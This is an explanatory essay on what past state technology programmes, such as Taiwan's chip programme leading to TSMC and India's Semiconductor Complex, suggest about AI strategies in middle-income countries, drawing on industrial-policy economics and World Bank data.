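# What past national technology programmes predict about AI strategies in middle-income countries

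## National technology plans, middle-income countries and AI capacity

A technology megaplan is a large, multi-year, state-directed programme meant to create a national capability in a chosen technology. Governments have launched them since the 1960s for aircraft, computers, chips and telephone equipment, and some are now launching them for artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1970s Taiwan's government paid a public laboratory to license chip-making technology from the American company RCA, and the laboratory's work led to TSMC, which now makes most of the world's most advanced chips. In 1976 Indonesia set up a state aircraft company, which flew a passenger plane of its own design in 1995. The company lost its state funding soon afterwards in the Asian financial crisis and never delivered the plane to an airline.

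Both governments spent heavily, but only one got a lasting industry. Can a government of modest means gain technological capability by spending money, and what do earlier attempts imply for AI? Capability here means what domestic people and organisations can design, make, adapt and repair without outside help, which is different from the equipment they own. A country can buy a data centre in a year or two and still be unable to run it once the foreign engineers go home.

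Megaplans are a form of industrial policy, which is any government action that deliberately changes what an economy produces. Some governments have used a market reserve, a rule that keeps the domestic market for domestic producers by shutting out imports or foreign firms. Others have given conditional support, which a firm loses if it misses set targets such as export sales. Both approaches use up government bandwidth, the capacity of officials to deal with many firms and industries at once and judge how well they are doing.

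According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), more than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by the middle of 2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, was among them. A strategy is often just a document, and it becomes a megaplan only when it has a budget, targets and a responsible agency. The countries that might plausibly attempt a megaplan are mostly middle-income or rich, and the outcome is much harder to predict for the middle-income ones.

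### Which countries are middle-income

Every July, the World Bank sorts countries into four groups by their gross national income per person in the previous year. Gross national income is everything a country's residents earn, including what they earn abroad. The table shows the two middle-income bands in force since July 2026, as listed in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), with some of the larger countries in each. Countries below these bands are low-income, and those above them are high-income.

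| Group | Income per person, 2025 | Larger members |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-middle-income | $1,176 to $4,635 | India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Kenya |
| Upper-middle-income | $4,636 to $14,375 | China, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, Viet Nam, Türkiye, Thailand, South Africa, Malaysia, Kazakhstan |

Viet Nam and the Philippines moved into the upper-middle-income group in July 2026, together with Jordan, Sri Lanka and Micronesia, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). No country moved down. Viet Nam's rise followed export growth of more than 15% in both 2024 and 2025, whereas Jordan moved up mainly because its statisticians revised the national accounts and found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than previously estimated. Fortune (2026) reported that the promotion will force Viet Nam and the Philippines to confront the "middle income trap",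 the tendency of countries to grow out of poverty and then stall before they become rich. Fear of that trap is one reason governments at this income level find technology programmes attractive, because wages have risen too far for the country to compete on cheap labour alone and few of its firms can yet compete with their own technology.

The income groups are a convenience, and it is easy to read too much into them. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* points out that there are no natural breaks in income at the thresholds, so living standards just above a line are much like those just below it. The World Bank also converts incomes at market exchange rates, averaged over three years, without adjusting for local prices. This is partly the right choice for AI, because a government pays for imported chips in dollars at world prices, and market rates show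 its power to buy them fairly well. But it pays teachers and most engineers in local currency, so market rates understate its power to hire them. The groups also can't be used to label most of the older megaplans, because the World Bank's series starts in 1987. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, are high-income today but were much poorer when they began their plans.

China fits poorly in the upper-middle-income group. Its income per person was $14,230 in 2025, about 1% short of the high-income line. According to an Our World in Data note republished by Human Progress, China spends a larger share of its output on research and development than many European countries and is a global leader in AI, but its output per hour worked remains far below that of rich countries. Its size also distorts the group's averages. By the figures in World Report Now's *Upper-middle income countries*, China has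 roughly 1.4 billion of the group's 3.1 billion people and $19.5 trillion of its $33.5 trillion in gross domestic product (GDP). Without China, the group's output per person falls from about $10,900 to about $8,200. A statement that "middle-income countries" produce strong AI models may be true only of China, which is a supplier to most of the others, so it is safer to treat China separately.

### The layers of AI

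AI capacity is capability at one or more layers of an AI system. The bottom layer is chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Data centres house thousands of chips and provide the electricity and cooling they need. Models are programs that a computer produces by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until they capture patterns in data. Data is therefore also a layer, and it is scarce for languages with little digitised text. Skilled people work at every layer. The top layer is applications, such as a tutoring service or a tool that reads chest scans, which are what most users see.

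AI models need processing power, or compute, for training, which creates a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model each time someone asks it a question. An existing model can also be fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a shorter time to fit a particular task or language. A government can train a model once and announce it, but it must keep paying for inference for as long as people use the model, and the cost grows with the number of users.

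Only a few companies, based in a few countries, lead at these layers. The World Bank lists the leading publicly traded AI companies at the end of 2025, and all of them have their headquarters in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. China is the only middle-income country among them. But Taiwan and South Korea are on the list because of their chip makers, and both ran technology megaplans when they were far poorer, so the list does not prove that latecomers cannot join it.

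A country can also be strong at one layer and absent from the next. Malaysia spent decades assembling and testing chips for foreign firms before a Malaysian company, SkyeChip, launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025. The chip shows capability in design, but manufacturing at 7 nanometres is a separate and much more expensive capability.

A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Open-source is a stronger term, and usually implies that the developer has also released the underlying code and granted broader rights. Developers of frontier models mostly keep the weights private and sell access. The World Bank's list of open models includes Llama and Gemma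 from the United States, Mistral from France, Falcon from the United Arab Emirates, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen from China.

Open weights change a latecomer's position more than anything in the older industries did. When Indonesia tried to build an aircraft industry, no manufacturer had published its blueprints. A company cannot take back weights it has released, but it can stop releasing new ones. The World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

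### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank describes three levels of ambition. A country can adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local needs, or advance AI by building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. Each level takes more money, skill and infrastructure than the one below.

Firms in developing countries are adopting AI with or without a national plan. In a World Bank survey of small firms in six developing economies, about 20% were using AI chatbots, not far below the American figure, though mainly for searching, writing and translation. Governments should judge national programmes against this baseline and not take credit for use that would have happened anyway. Adoption alone also has limits, because models can work poorly in places unlike those their training data came from. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too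 many laboratory tests. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients performed much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different.

Adaptation deals with such mismatches and can be cheap. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones and weak networks. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 per pupil. SEA-LION, for the languages of Southeast Asia, and Latam-GPT, for Latin America, are larger adaptation efforts that build on existing open models.

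The World Bank projects that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than the GDP of Viet Nam ($494 billion) or Malaysia ($472 billion). India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of about $1.14 billion, according to Singh and Sengupta (2025) in *Sovereign AI*. This is roughly 1/680 of the five companies' projected investment for that single year. The comparison is a little unfair to India because the companies are building for customers worldwide, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

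The World Bank's scale is weak at its upper end. It defines "advance" as building frontier models, and gives as examples India's Sarvam AI, the Falcon models from the United Arab Emirates (a high-income country) and InkubaLM, which an African company, Lelapa AI, trained directly in five African languages. These developers trained models from scratch, which takes real capability and goes beyond adaptation, but doesn't put the models at the frontier. Training from scratch is better treated as a step between adapting and advancing. A government that announces a "sovereign" or "national" model has usually either reached that step or fine-tuned somebody else's model.

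### Dependence and sovereign AI

Dependence is reliance on a foreign supplier who could withdraw or change the service. It is greater when replacing the supplier would take more money and time or reduce quality more. Suppose a tax office answers the public's questions with a foreign company's model, accessed over the internet. If the office holds its own documents and test questions and its software can work with another model, it can switch within weeks and may get slightly worse answers. The office would be far more dependent on the same company if the company also stored its records and the office employed no engineers, because switching could then take a year and a new contract.

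Sovereign AI is AI that a state controls enough to keep using, changing and governing it if foreign suppliers withdraw. Singh and Sengupta treat this as a continuum, since every country depends on others for something. The United States imports critical minerals for its chips, and China relies on American semiconductor technology. A government can seek control over training, inference, or both, but it may get less control than it thinks. A law that requires companies to store data inside the country does not stop a foreign company from managing that data. A model that was fully domestic at launch can become dependent as its operators add foreign services and updates. The World Bank prefers that countries use suppliers they can easily replace rather than own every layer of the AI stack.

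### Three meanings of success

People who argue about whether a megaplan worked often mean different things by "worked". They may mean that the plan met its target, built lasting capability, or was worth its cost.

A plan to install 10,000 AI chips in a national data centre meets its target when the last chip is switched on. It builds lasting capability if, some years later, local engineers can keep the machines running, researchers have trained useful models on them, and some of those people have started firms or taught others. Whether it was worth its cost depends on what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, for example if spent on renting compute from abroad or bringing reliable electricity to the 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa that lacked it in 2024. A programme can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. Indonesia's aircraft company achieved its technical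 goal, but the country still had no viable aircraft industry. A programme can also miss every target but train a generation of engineers who do valuable work in another industry.

Targets are the easiest of these to check, and governments choose them, so official accounts tend to report success in that sense. Capability takes a decade or more to become apparent. Whether a plan was worthwhile is the hardest to establish, because that requires estimating what would have happened without it.

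### From past programmes to a prediction

A forecast for AI has to say how much capability a given budget will leave behind. Singh and Sengupta write the relation for a single part of AI, such as data or compute, as

capacity = 1 − e^(−a·x)

where x is the money a government spends and capacity runs from 0 to 1. The number a is how well the country turns money into capacity, and Singh and Sengupta tie it to institutions, the depth of local suppliers and the quality of execution. Some made-up figures show why it is so important. If a is 1 for each billion dollars, the first billion brings capacity to 0.63 and a second one to only 0.86. If a is 0.25, the first billion brings it to 0.22, and the country must spend four billion to reach 0.63. For models they add a term that multiplies data capacity by compute capacity. A country with 0.9 in compute and 0.1 in data gets a product of 0.09, and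 one with 0.5 in each gets 0.25, so a government that buys a great many chips and neglects its data has wasted much of the money.

The equation sets out the problem but doesn't give the value of *a* for a particular country. The record of earlier programmes can help to estimate it. Economic theory suggests which conditions should raise or lower *a*, and when the state has a reason to intervene at all. Paired case histories, in which two countries tried something similar and got different results, show the mechanism at work, but they are few, and historians chose them knowing the outcomes. Statistical studies of many industries can test whether those that governments targeted outgrew comparable ones, although governments don't choose industries at random, which weakens the comparison.

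None of this evidence is about AI, which differs from aircraft and telephone exchanges in ways that make catching up both easier and harder. Weights that anyone can download make it cheaper, but the technology moves so quickly that a five-year plan may aim at a target that is out of date by the time the money arrives. The historical estimate therefore needs to be corrected with evidence about current AI programmes. Budgets and construction records show whether governments have carried out what they announced, which bears on execution and hence on *a*. Test scores measure how far a country's models are from the frontier on a particular date. Cost models translate a budget into chips and training runs at today's prices, so they go out of date fast. Past cut-offs of access to foreign technology show how real the danger of dependence is, and so how much a government should be willing to pay for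 capability it could otherwise rent.

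## Economic theory: when a state programme can close a technology gap

If a chip or aircraft industry would be profitable in a country, private firms should build it without a state plan, so a government that proposes a megaplan needs to explain why they haven't. Economists largely agree on the possible reasons. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) sorts them into externalities, coordination failures and industry-specific public inputs, and each calls for a different remedy.

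### Why firms may not build the industry themselves

An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than the firm that causes it. The first firm to make circuit boards in a country finds out what they cost to make there and who will buy them, and its rivals learn this for free. The engineers it trains leave for other companies. The firm pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it invests too little or never starts. The textbook remedy is to subsidise the activity that produces the benefit, such as training or research, by about the value that others receive. Juhász and colleagues also count national security as an externality, because a firm that stops relying on a foreign supplier makes the country safer but nobody pays it for that. Much of the case for sovereign AI relies on this kind of argument.

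A coordination failure occurs when each investment is profitable only if someone else makes another one. A company won't build a data centre in a city with no AI firms to rent it, and AI firms won't start there without a data centre. The country can remain without either, even though the two together would be profitable. In principle, the government can fix this cheaply by getting the investors to commit at the same time or by guaranteeing them against loss. If officials have diagnosed the problem correctly, the investments succeed and the guarantees cost nothing. If the government keeps having to pay out on its guarantees, the industry is probably unprofitable even with coordination.

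The state provides public inputs, such as roads, courts and schools, because markets undersupply them. Many of these inputs help some industries far more than others. A government has to put a new port somewhere, and a port beside a copper mine does little for a steelworks elsewhere. Fernandes and Reed (2026), in the World Bank report *Industrial Policy for Development*, give the example of a public institute in Costa Rica that worked with Intel to design a degree in semiconductor manufacturing. Governments can't provide such inputs without favouring some industries, so they may as well choose deliberately which ones.

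### Ignorance, capture and dropping losers

Few economists dispute this logic, but they commonly raise two practical objections. Officials may not know which industries produce large spillovers, since nobody can observe a spillover directly. Even well-informed officials may give in to firms that lobby for money. A World Bank briefing (2026) on *Industrial Policy for Development* quotes the economist Arthur Lewis on Ghana's Industrial Development Corporation, where members of parliament expected the corporation to hire staff without regard to merit, buy businesses at inflated prices and lend without security. In 1972, Argentina created a special tax regime for industry in Tierra del Fuego, its southernmost province, and planned to end it in 2007. It has since extended the regime to 2038, although the electronics made there still can't compete internationally on quality or price.

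Juhász and colleagues reply that a government doesn't need to pick winners reliably as long as it can stop supporting losers. An investor who backs twenty ventures expects some to fail, and a government that never had a failure would be taking too little risk. The US Department of Energy lost its money on Solyndra, a maker of solar cells, but a similar loan guarantee kept Tesla in business. In Chile, four successful projects of a public-private foundation, Fundación Chile, reportedly covered the cost of all its others. The most successful of the four was salmon farming.

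This reply deals with officials' ignorance better than with their capture by firms. Officials can recognise a failing firm without knowing in advance which firms will fail, but they still have to resist its lobbyists. The US government went on supporting Solyndra long after the company's prospects had gone. Juhász and colleagues recommend clear benchmarks, close monitoring and set procedures for changing course. The reply is also weaker for megaplans than for ordinary industrial policy, because a national aircraft or chip programme often backs a single company instead of spreading its bets. Dropping that company means ending the whole programme, which ministers find much harder.

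### Embedded autonomy

In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compared how Brazil, India and South Korea built computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s, and described the kind of state that can handle both problems. Such a state has embedded autonomy, meaning a coherent, professional civil service with close ties to the firms it deals with. Officials who lack independence end up serving the firms, while those who lack ties don't know what the firms can do and set targets that are too easy or impossible. Evans rejected the view that competitive markets are enough, and concluded that deliberate efforts to change a country's place in the world economy can succeed.

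The idea is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. An observer who knows that a ministry succeeded will tend to see its contacts with business as useful ties, and will call the same contacts cronyism in a ministry that failed. A fairer test is what officials did when a favoured firm missed its target. In nine case studies by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Dani Rodrik, as Venugopalan summarises them, conditions on state support worked when they were clear and officials monitored and enforced them. Italy's regional subsidies had reasonable conditions on paper, but political patronage and, in some cases, organised crime distorted how officials distributed the money. South Korea enforced its conditions and grew fast, but its conglomerates and the state came to depend on each other, and repeated bailouts followed.

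### Infant industries and the two tests

The oldest argument for a technology programme is the infant-industry argument, which Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List popularised. A new industry has high costs because it lacks experience, and it can't get experience because established foreign producers undersell it. Temporary protection lets it produce, learn and catch up.

The case for a state programme also requires that firms don't keep all the gains from their own learning, a condition politicians usually leave out. A firm that keeps them all can borrow against its future profits and doesn't need the state. *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (Melitz, 2005) models an industry in which firms learn from one another's production, so no single firm has a reason to bear the early losses. A state programme can then raise national income, provided it passes two tests.

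John Stuart Mill required in 1848 that a protected industry eventually survive without help. Charles Bastable later added that its benefits must exceed the cost of protecting it. Because the costs come first, a government has to discount the later benefits, meaning reduce them by the interest the money could have earned. If it spends $1 billion on an industry that survives unaided and repays the country $1.5 billion ten years later, the industry passes Mill's test. But it fails Bastable's at 5% interest, because the $1 billion would have grown to $1.63 billion. At 10%, the industry would have to return $2.59 billion. Many developing countries pay high interest on their debts, which makes Bastable's test stricter for them than for rich countries.

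American tinplate met Mill's test but not Bastable's. The United States put a high tariff on imported tinplate in 1890, and within ten years domestic mills supplied most of the market. According to the World Bank briefing, the industry would have emerged by about 1910 even without a tariff, because iron was getting cheaper. The mills' profits didn't make up for what canners, oil companies and roofers lost by paying more for tinplate.

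Melitz points out that the tests are difficult to apply because costs and benefits both change as the industry learns. The government also depends on the industry for information, and a firm whose subsidy depends on being weak has good reason to hide that it has become competitive. In *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection*, Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang (2025) work out the best policy for a government that can't see the firm's costs. It gives the most support at the start, reduces it steadily, and pays a one-off reward when the firm reports that it can compete. A government that could see the costs would do better to keep support constant until the firm caught up. When support declines, some firms will run out of it before they succeed, so even the best policy can't guarantee that the industry passes Mill's test. A few failures therefore don't prove that officials designed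 a programme badly.

Fernandes and Reed suggest a rougher check, in which officials measure how much labour and material the industry uses per unit of output and extend support only if that figure is falling faster than in industries without support. According to the briefing, most learning happens within three to five years. The briefing recommends reviewing support every three years and ending it after ten.

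### How long catching up takes

If the world price stays the same, a firm whose unit cost is twice that price must halve its cost to match it. If the firm's unit cost falls by 20% each time its cumulative output (everything it has made so far) doubles, this takes about 3.1 doublings, since 0.8^3.1 is about 0.5. By then, its cumulative output is about 8.6 times what it was when its cost was twice the world price.

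Foreign producers keep improving too, so the world price normally falls. The time the firm needs, in years, is then

t = ln G ÷ [ln(1 − d) − g × ln(1 − s)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and G is the firm's starting cost divided by the world price (here 2). The fall in cost with each doubling is s, the number of doublings a year is g, and the yearly fall in the world price is d. The part in square brackets is the speed at which the gap closes. If it is zero or negative, the firm never catches up.

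| Yearly fall in world price | Doublings of cumulative output per year | Years to reach the world price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 1 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 0.5 | about 112 |
| 20% | 1 | never |

In the last row, the firm improves as fast as its rivals, so its costs stay at twice the world price indefinitely. In the third row, the firm doubles its output every two years rather than every year. It still gains on its rivals, but too slowly for any government to wait. Small differences in the speed of learning can determine whether a programme takes six years or a century.

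Each doubling of cumulative output is also harder than the last. A firm that doubles it every year for 5.9 years must raise it 59-fold, which is more than most domestic markets can absorb. A market reserve gives the firm its first customers but limits it to the domestic market, whereas exports remove that limit.

A falling price also raises the cost of support. Suppose the world price starts at $100 and the firm has already made 1,000 units. It makes another 1,000 in the first year and doubles its output each year after that, and its unit cost changes once a year. If the price stays at $100, the firm loses about $350,000 before it breaks even. If the price falls 10% a year, it loses about $1.13 million. It earns back the $1.13 million, before interest, in its ninth year, and only if it is selling 256,000 units a year by then.

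An industry that reaches the world price can still lose market share, because its rivals keep improving. Fernandes and Reed describe a projection for the solar-panel subsidies in the United States' Inflation Reduction Act, which were due to last ten years. In the projection, the American share of the world market peaks at 32% and then falls to about 10% by 2050, compared with 2% without the subsidies. The government cancelled the subsidies after three years, following an election.

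A government can reduce the starting gap by helping firms license foreign technology, and it can help them double their cumulative output sooner by pushing them to export. It can do very little about the world price unless the country is very large. Officials therefore need to estimate how fast that price is falling before they decide how long support should last.

### The technology trap and short cycles

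Of 101 economies that were middle-income in 1960, fewer than 15 had become high-income by 2008. *Escaping the middle-income technology trap* (Andreoni and Tregenna, 2020) describes an economy as trapped when its structure and institutions don't lead its firms to upgrade their technology or add more value at home. It identifies three difficulties that reinforce one another. First, firms have to break into markets that a few countries dominate. In 2011, 16 countries produced about 80% of the world's manufacturing value added. Second, firms that enter as suppliers to foreign companies often import their parts and lose their links with local suppliers. Third, firms that break in and keep their local links still have to keep pace as the technology changes.

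The Korean economist Keun Lee attributes the middle-income trap to firms' limited capabilities. The usual arguments for subsidising research assume that firms can do research but do too little of it. Lee (2013), in *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap*, points out that many firms in developing countries do none, and calls this capability failure. Money alone won't help a firm that has no laboratory and has never developed a product. Lee compares industrial policy to education, in which the government's job is to choose good students and match them with good teachers. In Lee's sequence, firms first learn to operate foreign technology through licences, foreign investors or public laboratories. They then set up their own research departments and develop products jointly with others. Only then should they try to leap ahead into a new technology, usually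 in a consortium with public laboratories and with the state as an early customer.

Lee also recommends choosing technologies with short cycle times, meaning that new inventions quickly make old ones obsolete. Lee estimates cycle times from patents. South Korea and Taiwan specialised in short-cycle fields such as electronics, where the leaders' accumulated knowledge loses its value quickly, so a newcomer doesn't have to master all of it.

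The worked example seems to imply the opposite, since prices tend to fall fast where technology changes fast, but it follows one firm down a single learning curve. When a new generation of the technology arrives, the leader's experience with the old one counts for less and both sides have to learn again. If a latecomer enters the new generation with costs 20% above the world price, rather than 100%, and the price falls 10% a year, it catches up in about a year and a half instead of six years. Open-weight models similarly narrow the starting gap in AI, because a latecomer can begin from the latest release. But a firm needs skills to enter at the right moment, and without them it faces the fast-falling price and gains nothing from the new generation.

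Lee's evidence is suggestive but not decisive. It rests largely on a few successes, and South Korea and Taiwan may have been able to enter short-cycle fields because their firms were already capable. Critics may also doubt that one variable can explain so much, but Lee argues in *Schumpeterian Analysis of Economic Catch-up* (2013) that cycle time reflects many other features of a technology and explains development better than the alternatives.

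### Matching the policy to the country

Even a government with a sound reason to intervene may lack the means. Fernandes and Reed examine what 15 policy tools require of a country. Subsidies require fiscal space, which is the ability to raise taxes or borrow affordably. Subsidies that depend on a firm's performance also require bandwidth, because officials have to know the firms individually. Tariffs and rules that require local parts need a large market, so that protected firms can grow big enough to cut their costs. The table lists some of the combinations.

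| Bandwidth | Market | Fiscal space | Examples | Some feasible tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | Small | Mozambique, Cameroon | Industrial parks |
| Small | Large | Small | Brazil, Nigeria, Bangladesh | Industrial parks, import tariffs, deals that trade market access for technology |
| Large | Small | Small | Senegal, Rwanda | Industrial parks, skills programmes, help for exporters, quality standards |
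| Large | Large | Small | Indonesia, the Philippines | All of these |
| Large | Large | Large | India, China | All of these, plus production and innovation subsidies and public procurement |

Many governments choose tools that don't suit them. Low-income countries have the highest tariffs, although most have small markets. Their development plans target 13 industries on average, compared with five in rich countries, so they spread fewer capable officials over more industries. Upper-middle-income countries spend a record 4.2% of GDP on business subsidies, including forgone taxes.

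The typology is a rough guide, and Fernandes and Reed present it as one. They class each country as above or below the middle of the world ranking, which puts Japan in the same group as Indonesia. A national score also hides good agencies inside weak governments. Brazil counts as having small bandwidth, yet its agricultural research agency, Embrapa, produced benefits worth 17 times its costs by one estimate the briefing cites. For a single technology programme, the quality of the agency in charge probably matters more than the average quality of the civil service.

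Theory also gives reason to expect modest gains. Fernandes and Reed cite an estimate that correcting spillovers between industries yields a benefit of 0.6% to 2.1% of GDP. That is worth having, but East Asia's fastest-growing economies grew by more than 7% every year, and schooling, infrastructure and stable prices account for much of the difference.

### Six questions for every case

The theory leads to six questions that anyone can ask about a past programme or a current one.

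1. **Did the programme absorb an existing technology first?** A licence or a foreign partner reduces the starting gap, and Lee's stages begin there. A programme that starts with an original design takes on the largest gap with the least experience.

2. **Did it train people before it built plants?** Equipment without skilled staff produces little, so the firm learns slowly and its costs hardly fall.

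3. **Did its products face foreign competition?** Export sales show officials how good a firm is without their having to trust its own account, and they give it a market large enough to keep doubling output. World Trade Organization rules now forbid all but the poorest countries to tie subsidies to exports, so most middle-income governments have to get the same pressure by letting imports in.

4. **Did the government withdraw support from failures?** What counts is whether a firm that missed its targets actually lost money or protection, whatever the rules said.

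5. **Could firms get foreign parts and licences?** A firm that must use costly or inferior local parts starts further behind. One that relies on imports can lose them if a foreign government cuts off supply.

6. **Did funding last?** In the worked example a firm needed six years of support under fairly kind assumptions. This is compatible with dropping failures if the programme keeps its budget while individual firms lose theirs. It is much harder when the programme consists of one firm.

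## Case histories: semiconductors in Taiwan and India

In the mid-1970s the governments of Taiwan and India decided that their countries should make chips, and each went to an American company for the technology. Taiwan's programme led to TSMC, while India's first large commercial chip factory is still under construction. The minister in charge expects the factory to produce its first wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026).

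Comparing Taiwan and India rules out some explanations for the gap between them. The technology was the same, and Taiwan made its decision in 1974, only two years before India, so neither the technology nor the timing can account for much of the gap. This is John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in most respects and looks for the cause among the respects in which they differ.

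Taiwan and India differed in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each difference mattered. In 1976 Taiwan's income per person was already several times India's, one party had ruled it for decades, and it had close ties to the United States. The comparison is more useful for ruling out causes, because anything both countries did can't have been enough by itself to explain Taiwan's success.

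Historians also chose these cases knowing the result. They write about Taiwan's chip programme because it produced TSMC, and a laboratory that took the same steps but produced nothing lasting would attract few books. Taiwan's biotechnology programme offers a partial check, because it evidently failed under the same state and many of the same advisers. The government made biotechnology a priority in 1982 on the advice of its Science and Technology Advisory Group, which also advised on chips. Thirty years later, according to the National Research Council's *21st Century Manufacturing* (2013), it was not clear that the modest results justified the large investment. Around 2010, biotechnology brought in 0.42% of the revenue of Taiwan's main science park, at Hsinchu, while chips brought in 68%.

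### Taiwan: from a licence to a factory

In the early 1970s foreign companies assembled and tested chips in Taiwan, and the only local producer was a small firm making simple transistors. In 1973 Y.S. Sun, the economics minister, merged three state research centres into the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI). Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* puts its first budget at NT$210 million, about $16 million in today's money. ITRI had 400 employees, ten with doctorates. Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese engineer working at RCA in the United States, advised Sun to focus on chips. Pan estimated that the technology would need $10 million and four years to take root, according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan became top chip manufacturer with US help. Can it stay there?*

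A committee of Chinese-origin engineers working in America advised ITRI to spend the money on learning the whole of chip manufacturing and running a demonstration factory that would sell its output. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) records that some Taiwanese officials and Chinese-American engineers objected because they thought the state should create good conditions for innovation and leave manufacturing and sales to companies. It was a reasonable objection, but Taiwanese companies were still unwilling to invest in 1980, when ITRI's factory had been running for more than two years.

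ITRI signed its licence with RCA on 5 March 1976 and sent 19 engineers to RCA the following month, according to IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*. In all, 37 went. They learned a process that made chips with features about 7 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Smaller features let a factory fit more circuitry on each wafer, and Intel was already moving to 3 microns. RCA's process was out of date, but RCA had used it long enough to work out its faults. The company also taught testing, factory management and cost accounting. Robert Tsao, an ITRI engineer on the project, told the Computer History Museum (2012) that its purpose was to transfer an industrial technology as well as to do research, by which he meant that the engineers had to be able to mass-produce chips economically. For skills RCA could not teach, ITRI turned to other companies. A small Californian company taught it to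 make masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, and Hewlett-Packard taught it quality control.

The demonstration factory began its pilot run at the end of 1977. RCA had guaranteed a yield, the share of chips that work, of at least 17%, and ITRI reached 70% to 80%. A wafer costs the same to process however many of its chips work, so a higher yield makes each working chip cheaper. If a wafer costs $100 and holds 100 chips, each working chip costs $5.88 at a yield of 17% and $1.33 at 75%. Tsao attributed the high yield to new equipment and staff who were overqualified for factory work, including several people with doctorates from Princeton.

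In 1980 the government created United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) because private investors still thought chips too risky. The government took 44% of the shares. ITRI gave UMC a large part of its chip-making equipment and 31 of its staff, designed its masks, and found its first customer, a Taiwanese watchmaker. UMC began operating in 1982. ITRI kept improving its own process, reaching 3 microns by 1983 and 1 micron by 1988. The ministry paid for this work through four-year contracts. Ding-Yuan Yang, one of the project's leaders, later credited these contracts with giving the work continuity.

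ITRI was nevertheless losing ground. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at the American chip maker Texas Instruments, thought ITRI could not keep pace with his former employer or Intel because it had no real commercial base or volume sales. A laboratory that makes few chips doubles its cumulative output slowly, so it moves slowly along the learning curve. Around 1984 Taiwan's premier offered Chang the leadership of ITRI to turn its research into business, and in 1987 Chang founded Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

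TSMC was the first company to work only as a foundry, making chips to other companies' designs and selling none of its own. Chang later explained the choice partly by Taiwan's weakness in patents. Most patent disputes were about circuit designs, so a company that only manufactured was least exposed to them. The government supplied about 48% of the capital. The Dutch electronics company Philips paid about $58 million for 27.5%, and contributed manufacturing technology and licences to its patents. Taiwanese investors took the rest, some under pressure from officials.

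TSMC had to sell abroad because few companies in Taiwan designed chips in 1987, and it still sells mostly abroad. Foreign customers gave it the volume that ITRI had lacked, and they could go elsewhere if its chips were late or faulty. But relying on them has left Taiwan's economy heavily exposed to one industry and to American demand. In 2024, North American customers provided about 70% of TSMC's revenue, and chips made up about a third of Taiwan's exports.

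### India: Semiconductor Complex Limited

India's first chip programme was a single, wholly state-owned company, Semiconductor Complex Limited (SCL). Indira Gandhi's cabinet approved it in 1976, and politicians then fought over whether to put the plant in Madras or in Mohali, in Punjab, as ThePrint's *Indira Gandhi, Zail Singh and a fire in Mohali* recounts. The plant went to Mohali, and SCL started production in 1984.

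SCL took its process from a Californian company, American Microsystems. It made 5-micron chips, according to NTI's *Semiconductor Complex Limited (SCL)*. That was nominally better technology than ITRI had started with seven years earlier, but SCL was further behind the leader. Intel had been making chips at 1.5 microns since 1982, so SCL's features were more than three times as wide as Intel's, while ITRI's had been little more than twice as wide as the leader's in 1977. The Tribune's *When India's dream of becoming semiconductor powerhouse was shattered* argues that the rest of the world was not too far ahead of SCL in the early 1980s. That was truer of 1976, when the cabinet took its decision, than of 1984. ITRI went from licence to working factory in less than two years, while India took eight years to go from approval to production.

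SCL sold mainly within India, and government bodies were important customers. NTI, an American nuclear-security organisation, classifies the plant as a missile-production facility. A missile programme needs small numbers of very reliable chips and will pay a high price for them. It is a dependable customer, but it gives a factory neither the volume nor the pressure to cut costs that TSMC got from its buyers.

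A fire broke out at Mohali just before midnight on 7 February 1989 and burned until the next morning. It badly damaged the production and research areas but spared the building where SCL designed its chips, according to a statement three weeks later by the minister responsible, K.R. Narayanan (Parliament of India, *Papers Laid on the Table*, 1989). Narayanan put the loss at about 600 million rupees, roughly $40 million at the time. About half of the 850 staff had lost their place of work. The government intended to rebuild on the same site and keep the trained staff together.

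The cause of the fire is still disputed. The Tribune's *Mohali's Semiconductor Complex Ltd at the centre of BJP-Congress face-off* reports that politicians from India's two main parties still argue over it and that the official inquiry was inconclusive.

Rebuilding took most of the 1990s, partly because India ran short of foreign currency in 1991 and SCL had to import its equipment. By then the leading chipmakers were several generations ahead. In 2006 the government turned the company into a research laboratory under the Department of Space, which used it to make small batches of specialised chips. The laboratory still runs, but Manish Tewari, the MP for nearby Chandigarh, complained in the Indian Parliament of repeated delays in modernising it and said that nobody had published a full audit of the fire or of the decline that followed.

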